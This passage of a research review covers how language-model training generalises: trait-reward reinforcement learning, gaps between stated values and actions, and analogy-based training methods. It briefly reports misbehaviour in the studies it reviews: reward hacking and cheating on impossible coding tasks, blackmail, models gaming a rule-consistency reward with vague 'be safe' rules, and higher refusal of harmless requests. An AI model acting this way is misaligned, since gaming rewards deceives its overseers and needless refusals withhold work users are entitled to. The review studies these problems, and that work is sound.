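Training on scores can also generalise broadly if the scores reward the right thing. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study from June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations used to train these traits made up 5% of the training data. They came from twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering, and presented situations in which neither generic helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough. A baseline model was trained with the same amount of computing on ordinary training data alone.

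The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that differed from the training data, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The gains included less deception and less reward hacking.

In the most important control, another model trained on the same conversations but was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with trait rewards improved significantly on seven. So the gains depended on what the reward measured.

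Varied examples could explain this, as a blue ball does in the first example. A narrow rule that earns rewards in medical conversations won't earn many in engineering ones. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the trait training to health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating, the share of honest outcomes rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

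The researchers suggest that training strengthens broad traits the model already has. A model trained on a lot of text about honest people may start out favouring "be honest" over "be honest about medicine", so rewards that fit both rules equally well still strengthen the broader one. In the red-and-round example, by contrast, the learner starts out favouring the wrong rule.

The trait-trained model was also more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain the whole gain, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only the questions that both models answered.

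This is strong evidence that a model can learn good conduct that generalises without training on written reasons for it. Each conversation did come with written criteria describing a good response and the failures to avoid, but the model learned from a numerical reward. Nobody has compared these rewards with training on reasons using the same model, situations and tests, so we can't tell from Anthropic's and OpenAI's results which works better.

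### Reciting reasons without acting on them

A model that trains on reasons may learn to recite them without acting on them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes this "knowing-doing gap" in a game of repeated choices with uncertain rewards. Gemma 2 27B had to calculate a value for each option, including a bonus for rarely tried options, and then pick the one with the highest value. It could get the values approximately right and still choose a different option.

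The gap between what models say and what they do also appears in advice. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which of ten values, such as security and kindness, should guide the advice in a given situation. The models then gave the advice, either directly or after reasoning in steps. The study scored how well the advice agreed with the stated values, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.30. GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it answered directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first. Reasoning also lowered agreement in Llama and Qwen models, but raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash. Editing the final advice improved agreement more than editing the reasoning did. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only limited agreement between declared values and decisions in both humans and language models.

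None of those models had trained on reasons for the behaviour in question, but Kutasov and colleagues tested models that had. Among models trained on different sets of documents about the constitution, those that remembered it better also gave more fitting answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. This is reassuring, but models trained on more text could have improved at all three for separate reasons. The advice experiment is better evidence against mere recitation, because a model trained only on giving advice behaved better when it had to act.

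Worryingly, after training on the documents, models still gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, so some of what these models learned seems to be knowledge about a character called Claude that they didn't fully apply to themselves.

Training can also directly reward agreement between a model's reasons and its actions. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and separately give it a request of that type. Copies of the model score whether the response follows the stated rule. Reinforcement learning then changes either the behaviour to fit the rule or the rule to fit the behaviour.

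With Llama-3.1-8B, changing the behaviour cut the success rate of harmful requests in a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Changing the rules made them much more accurate. When another model used the rules to write requests that Llama should refuse, Llama refused 92% of them, up from 36% before training. Agreement between rules and responses also improved for two types of request left out of training.

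It is less clear that the stated rule improves behaviour more than ordinary feedback does. Pres and colleagues trained one model to behave in line with its stated rule, and another with judges who saw only its responses and no rule. The second model did slightly better on the test with newly written requests. Models can also easily earn the reward for agreement between rule and behaviour by stating a vague rule. Without extra safeguards, they often drifted towards using "be safe" for every situation, a rule that fits almost any response.

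## Teaching by analogy

A teacher can show a rule at work in a familiar case instead of stating it. The learner then has to see that the new case works the same way, for example that the bracket in 3(x − 2) works like the friends' ticket vouchers. The learner may fail to see this, but one who succeeds has found what the two cases share and might recognise it in a third.

### Matching relations

The source and target of an analogy can have little in common apart from their matching relations. Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this with a medical puzzle in *Analogical Problem Solving*. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue on the way to it. Weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim weak rays at the tumour from many directions at once. A story about a general attacking a fortress has the same structure.

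| Fortress story (source) | Radiation problem (target) |
|---|---|
| A fortress stands in the centre of a country | A tumour lies inside the body |
| Only the whole army can capture it | Only strong rays can destroy it |
| A large force on any one road would set off mines | Strong rays along any one path would destroy healthy tissue |
| Small groups take different roads and arrive together | Weak rays come from different directions and meet at the tumour |

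The psychologist Dedre Gentner set out what makes such a match a good one in her structure-mapping theory of 1983. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, list its three main constraints:

- Each thing has one counterpart. If the fortress stands for the tumour in one row, it stands for the tumour in every row.
- Matching relations connect matching things. If "the groups converge on the fortress" matches "the rays converge on the tumour", then the groups match the rays.
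- Deeper systems of relations count for more than isolated ones. The mines rule out a direct attack, and that is why the general divides the army. This chain of reasons matters more than the fact that both cases involve danger.

Even this analogy is incomplete, because the army does not fully correspond to the rays. The mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would do the destroying themselves.

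Structure mapping explains why an analogy works once both cases are described in suitable terms, but critics object that finding those terms is the hard part. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* that a dog has four legs, is a mammal and lives with people, and that a learner must work out which of these facts a given analogy uses.

### People often miss an analogy they could use

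Gick and Holyoak ran several experiments with American undergraduates. In the first two groups of rows below, people given a hint were told that an earlier story might help, but not how. In the last group of rows, the same people tried the problem before and after being asked to use the story.

| Set-up | Condition | Solved the radiation problem |
|---|---|---|
| Story in a booklet, open to rereading | No story | 8% |
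| | Parade story and hint | 49% |
| | Fortress story and hint | 76% |
| Fortress story memorised with two unrelated stories | No hint | 20% |
| | Hint | 92% |
| Fortress story memorised alone | Before the hint | 41% |
| | After the hint | 76% |

The figures for the booklet include partial solutions, and the groups with three memorised stories had only 12 and 15 people. Even so, the effect of the hint is very large. The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. Of the 15 people who got no hint, 12 said it hadn't occurred to them to use any of the stories. They could almost certainly have applied what they remembered, but they didn't notice that it was relevant.

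The parade story shows that the relations matter as well as the solution. In it, a general also sends small groups down many roads, but he does so to put on a parade that the whole country can see. The story describes the solution in almost the same words, but the problem is different, and fewer people could use the story.

Pedone (2001) summarises these experiments and a 1983 follow-up. About 10% of people found the solution without a story, about 30% found it after reading one, and roughly another 50% found it after a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) also describe unprompted transfer as much less frequent when the two cases come from different fields and look unalike. In the 1983 follow-up, Gick and Holyoak had people compare two stories with the same structure, which made unprompted transfer more common. They proposed that comparing the stories helps people extract the shared principle,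 which is then easier to recall than either story.

Analogies also led people to propose fewer other solutions. Those who read the fortress story in the booklet averaged 1.2, compared with 2.1 for people with no story. Only 2% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% without the story.

A false analogy can also mislead. In another experiment, people first had to solve the general's problem themselves. Many suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another. Of those people, 42% then suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 14% of the others. Spreading it over time doesn't work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and healthy tissue equally.

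Applying an analogy and noticing one are separate skills, which matters for training. A model given a hint in its prompt doesn't have to notice that the hint is relevant, since it is obviously there to be used. But on a new problem after training, the model has to recognize which earlier lesson applies without being told.

### What language models can do

Early results on language models conflicted. According to Musker and colleagues, Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3 did as well as people or better on most of their analogy tests. In one kind of test, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change another string in the same way, so "i j k l" becomes "i j k m".

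Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then repeated the letter tests with the alphabet in a different order, or with symbols instead of letters. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), people did much better than any of the models, whose scores dropped even with small changes. One typical mistake was to replace the last letter with a fixed character, which would give "i j k e" in the problem above. That rule fits the example, but it copies the letter instead of the relation between the letters.

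Later models did better. Musker and colleagues invented tasks unlikely to appear in training data. In one, "horse" becomes four asterisks, "chicken" two exclamation marks and "ant" six exclamation marks, and the solver has to say what "human" becomes. The answer is two asterisks, because the number of symbols is the number of legs and asterisks mark mammals. The best model did at least as well as people in every version of this task, and better where two properties had to be combined. But in a simpler task about pairs such as "square" and "rectangle", reordering the examples or including an irrelevant one reduced models' performance more than people's.

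*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark in which models could identify an analogous story if it also looked similar on the surface, but struggled if it didn't. The newest test, *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), targets this difficulty by requiring models to apply a relation from a real object or physical process to changes in an abstract grid. A range of models did worse than people, but they solved several tasks they had failed when asked directly once a method had them reflect on and revise their ideas.

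Analogies therefore seem to work least well when they require a learner to ignore appearances, and these analogies would matter most for transfer to new subjects.

### Whether the example has to be relevant

A model that improves after reading an analogous problem may have benefited from seeing a worked problem of any kind, or from the format of the answer, rather than from the analogy.

Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Relevant or Random* on analogical prompting, which asks a model to recall and solve a few related problems before the one it was given. They also tried asking instead for random mathematics problems or for biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy (%) on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and five reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection.

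| Examples the model wrote first | GSM8K | MATH | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related problems | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Random mathematics problems | 75.1 | 36.3 | – |
| Biology questions | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

In mathematics, photosynthesis helped more than a related problem did. Two Llama models showed the same pattern on GSM8K.

The explanation was that related problems tend to be as hard as the original, so the model often got them wrong. In a sample of 50 examples of each kind, it had solved 62% of the related problems and 86% of the random ones. When the team replaced the model's answers with mostly correct ones from GPT-4, every kind of example helped more.

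Qin and colleagues' results on MATH suggest that an analogy's relevance matters, although they conclude that accuracy matters and relevance doesn't. Once the answers in the analogies were corrected, related problems gave 44.4%, compared with 40.0% for random mathematics problems and 41.2% for problems that the model had picked as not applicable. The correction added 7.4 points with related problems and at most 1.4 with the others. On GSM8K, the scores with all three kinds of problem were within half a point of each other. A plausible reading is that an analogy helps on hard problems if its own solution is right, and that an analogy with a wrong solution does more damage the more closely it resembles the target problem.

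The models in this study are old, and no one seems to have published a repeat with current ones. The study also tested prompts, not training. When Tu and colleagues trained models with hints, the right hints helped, but hints from other problems had almost no effect. Still, the original finding is a good reason to include an unrelated example of the same length in any test of analogies, and most of the training methods below were tested without one.

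### Training on a similar problem first

Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *MetaLadder*, used SFT to teach models to think of a similar problem before solving the one in front of them. Each training example contains, in order:

1. the problem
2. its type and a method for solving it
3. a similar problem with its solution
4. the original problem again
5. its solution

In one original problem, the task is to find what Michael pays for a $430 suit and $190 shoes with a $100 discount. In the similar problem, Sarah buys an $850 laptop and a $50 mouse with a $150 discount. GPT-4o-mini wrote the additions for about 15,000 problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. These analogies are much closer than the one between the fortress and tumour problems, and resemble two exercises on the same page of a textbook.

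In its most useful control, the team trained the model on the same similar problems as separate examples, so the model saw both problems but never saw one used to solve the other. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the test sets of GSM8K and MATH ("same sources") and on four other collections of mathematics problems ("other sources").

| Training | Llama3-8B, same sources | Llama3-8B, other sources | DeepSeekMath-7B, same sources | DeepSeekMath-7B, other sources |
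|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems only | 40.5 | 33.9 | 49.3 | 46.3 |
| Both problems, as separate examples | 43.2 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 50.1 |
| MetaLadder | 44.3 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 51.1 |
| MetaLadder, no similar problem at test time | 46.7 | 38.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 |

Most of the gain came from having more problems to train on. Putting the two problems together added only 1.0 to 1.3 points on the other sources. The paper's reported leads of 4.7 and 6.5 points over this control are for its best variants, which were also trained on extra examples, including the model's own correct solutions.

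Even the small lead may not come from the analogy, because MetaLadder's examples also name the method and repeat the question, and the control's examples do neither. In tests with Llama on the same sources, removing the similar problem lowered the score by 1.4 points, while removing the repeated question lowered it by 2.5.

The last row of the table shows that scores rose when the trained models skipped the similar problem and went straight from the method to the repeated question. Lin, Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had absorbed the analogy into their weights. It could also mean that writing a similar problem at test time introduces mistakes, as it did for GPT-3.5.

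One of the paper's examples supports the second explanation. The model has to add up the roots of 1/x + 5x² = 6x − 24. It first invents a similar equation, 1/x + 4x² = 5x − 15, and rewrites it as 4x³ − 5x² + 5x − 1 = 0, where the last two terms should be +15x + 1. It then makes the same two mistakes in the original problem, writing 5x³ − 6x² + 6x − 1 = 0 instead of 5x³ − 6x² + 24x + 1 = 0. Both final answers are still right because the sum of the roots depends only on the first two coefficients. The model did transfer something from one problem to the other, including the errors.

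### From familiar cases to rare ones

Models sometimes apply a method correctly to a familiar case but fail to apply it to an unfamiliar one. *Self-supervised Analogical Learning using Language Models* (Zhou, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly answered whether Gandhi was absent from India's Independence Day celebrations in 1947. When asked whether Bruce Lee was absent from a campus event in Seattle on a certain day in 1964, it answered that he was there, although it had the information that he was in California. Both questions require the same steps: find when and where the event took place, find where the person was, and compare the two places.

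Their method, SAL, gets these steps from cases that the model handles well:

1. The model rewrites a question in abstract form, with the names taken out.
2. It writes 20 concrete questions that fit the abstract one.
3. It answers each of them ten times, and the method keeps those on which at least nine answers agree.
4. It writes short Python programs that solve these easier questions step by step, and the method keeps programs that also work on the other similar questions.
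5. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write such programs from the concrete and the abstract questions.

For mathematics, SAL instead splits a problem into smaller ones until the answers from the model's programs agree. No step uses the correct answers to the original questions, although a larger model helped write the starting examples that taught the model these skills.

The team trained Mistral-7B on questions from the training sets of StrategyQA, HotpotQA and GSM8K. The ARC science exam and CommonsenseQA were not in the training data, so they test transfer. The table gives accuracy (%) on unseen questions.

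| Training data | StrategyQA | HotpotQA | GSM8K | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples | 56.1 | 50.3 | 45.0 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| Plus programs from similar questions | 58.8 | 51.5 | 43.7 | 68.3 | 72.0 |
| Plus programs from split-up mathematics problems | 59.7 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 74.7 |

The programs from similar questions are the analogical part of the method. They helped on the two collections they came from but not on the two new ones. Scores on ARC and CommonsenseQA rose only after the team added the mathematics programs, by three questions out of 112 and four out of 336.

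In another check, with more encouraging results, the team threw out programs that simply passed the whole question, slightly reworded, to a language model. Accuracy on StrategyQA then fell to 45.8% for the model trained only on the starting examples, but SAL's model still scored 56.4%. The model had therefore learned from SAL to break questions into steps, at least for the kinds of question it trained on.

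### Descriptions that fit many problems

In *RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a model learns to write the useful lesson itself. These lessons, called reasoning abstractions, are short descriptions of a procedure or fact that could help with a problem. They resemble the general hints in NuRL, except that the system also writes them at test time, without seeing a solution.

One problem is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The description suggests writing each divisor as a list of exponents, with 2³ × 5² as an example. The solver has to apply this idea to 2025, which is 3⁴ × 5². It correctly infers that the set must include a multiple of 3⁴ and a multiple of 5², though one divisor can meet both conditions.

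RLAD trains two models. The reward for the one that writes descriptions is the solver's success rate:

reward for a description = share of correct solutions when the solver reads it

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct solution written with a description and 0 for a wrong one. It makes some attempts without a description, and these always receive 0, so that it can't get rewards by ignoring the descriptions. A judge checks that descriptions don't contain the answer. The writer starts by imitating descriptions from OpenAI's o4-mini.

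The solver, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on easy problems and then medium ones. The hard problems in the table come from the same collection but were used only for testing. DAPO is reinforcement learning on the same training problems without descriptions. All figures are accuracy (%).

| Training | AIME 2025, no description | AIME 2025, with descriptions | Hard problems, no description | Hard problems, with descriptions |
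|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 36.3 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| DAPO | 37.9 | 34.9 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| RLAD | 38.0 | 42.5 | 23.5 | 24.8 |

RLAD beat DAPO's better result by 4.5 points on AIME and 2.9 on the hard problems with descriptions, and by 0.1 and 1.9 points without them. Most of the benefit on AIME therefore depended on having the descriptions available. This matters less than it would for a teacher's hint, because the system can write new descriptions whenever it needs them, but the solver had learned little that it could use without them.

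Writing descriptions takes extra computing, so the team also compared the methods with equal numbers of attempts. With 16 attempts for each of 16 descriptions, the solver got 71% of the AIME problems right at least once, compared with 65% for 256 attempts without descriptions. Different descriptions seem to push the solver towards different approaches, while repeated attempts without them tend to use the same one.

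The descriptions also helped a much stronger solver, o4-mini, raising its accuracy from 80.4% to 85.8%, even though the writer had learned by imitating o4-mini. Separately, Qu and colleagues report that such descriptions gave an average improvement of 30% over 37 tasks in fields including law and healthcare. Those descriptions were added to the prompt, so the result doesn't show how training with descriptions affects a model in a new field. Qu and colleagues also don't report the solver's accuracy with descriptions that belong to other problems, which would show how much the improvement depends on the content.

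### The same problem in words, graphs and code

A cleaner test of transfer keeps the structure of a problem fixed and changes everything else. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues did this with planning problems. Suppose you're making a salad. Boiling the eggs takes 10 minutes, chopping the vegetables takes 5, and mixing takes 2 and has to come last. With enough cooks, the salad takes 12 minutes, because the eggs boil while somebody chops. In general, the shortest possible time is the total duration of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another.

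The team wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph (a list of which steps come before which) and as a Python program with its input. They used several kinds of SFT, as well as GRPO, to train Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on one form, then tested the models on all three.

Models trained on graphs or code usually did well on problems in the same form, but not reliably on problems in ordinary language. On the salad problem, a model trained on graphs would tend to answer 17 because it added up all the times. It could find the longest path in a graph but failed to identify the recipe as a longest-path problem. The students who remembered the fortress story but didn't think to use it failed in much the same way.

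Some practice in the new form fixed this. The next table gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy (%) on 225 planning problems written in ordinary language, after the same number of GRPO training steps in each case.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80 steps on language | 69.8 |
| 40 steps on graphs, then 40 on language | 78.2 |
| 40 steps on language, then 40 on graphs | 43.1 |

A model that learned the procedure on graphs first did better than one trained only on language, even though the test was in language. It also did better in African American Vernacular English, a dialect it hadn't trained on, scoring 57.3% against 50.7%.

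Training first in code and then in words gave mixed results when the model was tested on a different subject. A model trained this way on mathematics got 23.0% of physics problems right, compared with 13.5% for one trained on mathematics in words alone. From physics to mathematics, the gap was only one percentage point. On the planning problems, the model learned slowly in code and ended up worse than one trained on language alone, so a source case evidently helps only if the model masters it first.

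Lin, Hofmann and colleagues interpret the successful transfer as analogy. They measured how closely the structure of each test problem matched the training problems that the model had learned to solve:

match = 0.4 × overlap in the steps' durations + 0.6 × overlap in the links between steps

Success correlated slightly more strongly with having a few very close matches than with having many moderate ones. For the model trained on graphs and then language, the correlations were 0.265 and 0.245. The difference is so small that the analogical interpretation remains mostly a way of describing the result.

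### What an analogical critique would say

None of these methods uses an analogy as feedback on a model's own attempt, and no published experiment seems to do so. The closest method is *ASPECT* (Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), which is for agents in simulated environments. In one example, an agent that has learned to pick up a blue box has to pick up a yellow toy duck. A language model rewrites the description of the scene so that the duck becomes a blue box, a second network produces the matching image, and the agent acts as it did in training.

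Their theory requires every action to earn the same reward in the new scene as in the translated one, and to lead to matching results. The old policy then does exactly as well as before. If picking up the duck requires a gentler grip, the analogy fails, however alike the descriptions are. ASPECT uses the analogy only when the agent acts, and doesn't change the agent's policy.

An analogical critique would instead compare a mistake to a familiar one. For the attempt that began with 3x − 2 = 12, it might read:

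"Three friends buy tickets, and each has a £2 voucher. Your first line charges them for three tickets but takes off only one voucher."

Unlike the plain ticket analogy, this refers to the attempt and says where it went wrong. It doesn't mention brackets, and it doesn't supply the 6. It could enter training in any of the ways that ordinary critiques and hints do:

- *Revision.* The model would have to turn the remark about vouchers into 3x − 6 = 12.
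- *Self-distillation.* The self-teacher would have to make the same connection while re-scoring the attempt, and so prefer "6" to "2" after "3x −".
- *Hint.* The prompt for a new attempt would ask how much three friends save if each has a £2 voucher.

Of the three methods, self-distillation would probably suffer most from a misunderstood analogy. If the self-teacher doesn't connect the vouchers with the bracket, its probabilities won't change where they should and may change elsewhere, for example by rising for words about tickets. With revision, a program can discard revisions that still give the wrong answer. A hint has the advantage of giving away little of the solution, but a weak model may get nothing from it.

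In each case, the model might still learn only to fix this equation. If an analogy and a direct correction lead to the same revision, training on that revision is the same, since the critique is no longer in the prompt. If analogies have a special benefit, it must come from leading to different solutions or from training the model to produce the analogy as well. The odd-one-out agents benefited from predicting explanations, so having the model predict the analogy would be worth testing.

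### A decisive experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers would train copies of one model on the same problems, with the same rewards and number of attempts, and vary only the text that each copy reads after a failure.

| Group | Text after the failed attempt |
|---|---|
| Score alone | "Incorrect." |
| Direct critique | "The 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, but your first line multiplies only the x." |
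| Analogical critique | The two sentences about tickets and vouchers |
| Unrelated example | Two sentences of the same length about a train's speed |

One model would write all the critiques while seeing the same solution, and neither kind of critique could include the corrected line. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might reflect how much of the answer each critique revealed.

The tests would then separate the problems' structure from their appearance. Suppose a shop's program adds up the prices of 4 items that cost p pounds each.

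| Test | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind | Solve 5(y − 4) = 10 | y = 6 |
| New subject, same structure | The program takes off £3 inside the loop, once for each item. What is the total? | 4p − 12 |
| Lookalike, different structure | The program takes off £3 after the loop has finished. What is the total? | 4p − 3 |

A model that had learned the relation would get all three right. One that had learned "always multiply the amount you take off" would get the second right but answer 4p − 12 on the third, just as some people spread the radiation over time because a story gave them the idea. If the model had learned only a step in algebra, neither of the last two scores would change. If the unrelated example helped as much as the analogy, the benefit would not come from matching relations.

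Current models answer these questions easily, so a real experiment would need many harder ones with the same design, perhaps based on invented rules that no model could have seen. With 1,000 problems in each test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two groups has one of about 2.2, so a 5-point gap would be unlikely to come from the choice of problems alone. Repeated runs and at least two model families would guard against the erratic behaviour that Qwen models have shown with meaningless training signals.

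Two additions would borrow from the research on people. Some models could train on two analogical critiques of each mistake, such as one about vouchers and one about luggage allowances, because comparing two stories made unprompted transfer more common in people. Every test on a new subject could also run twice, once as written and once with a remark that the problem works like one from training. A much higher score with the remark would mean that the model had learned the lesson but failed to apply it without a hint.
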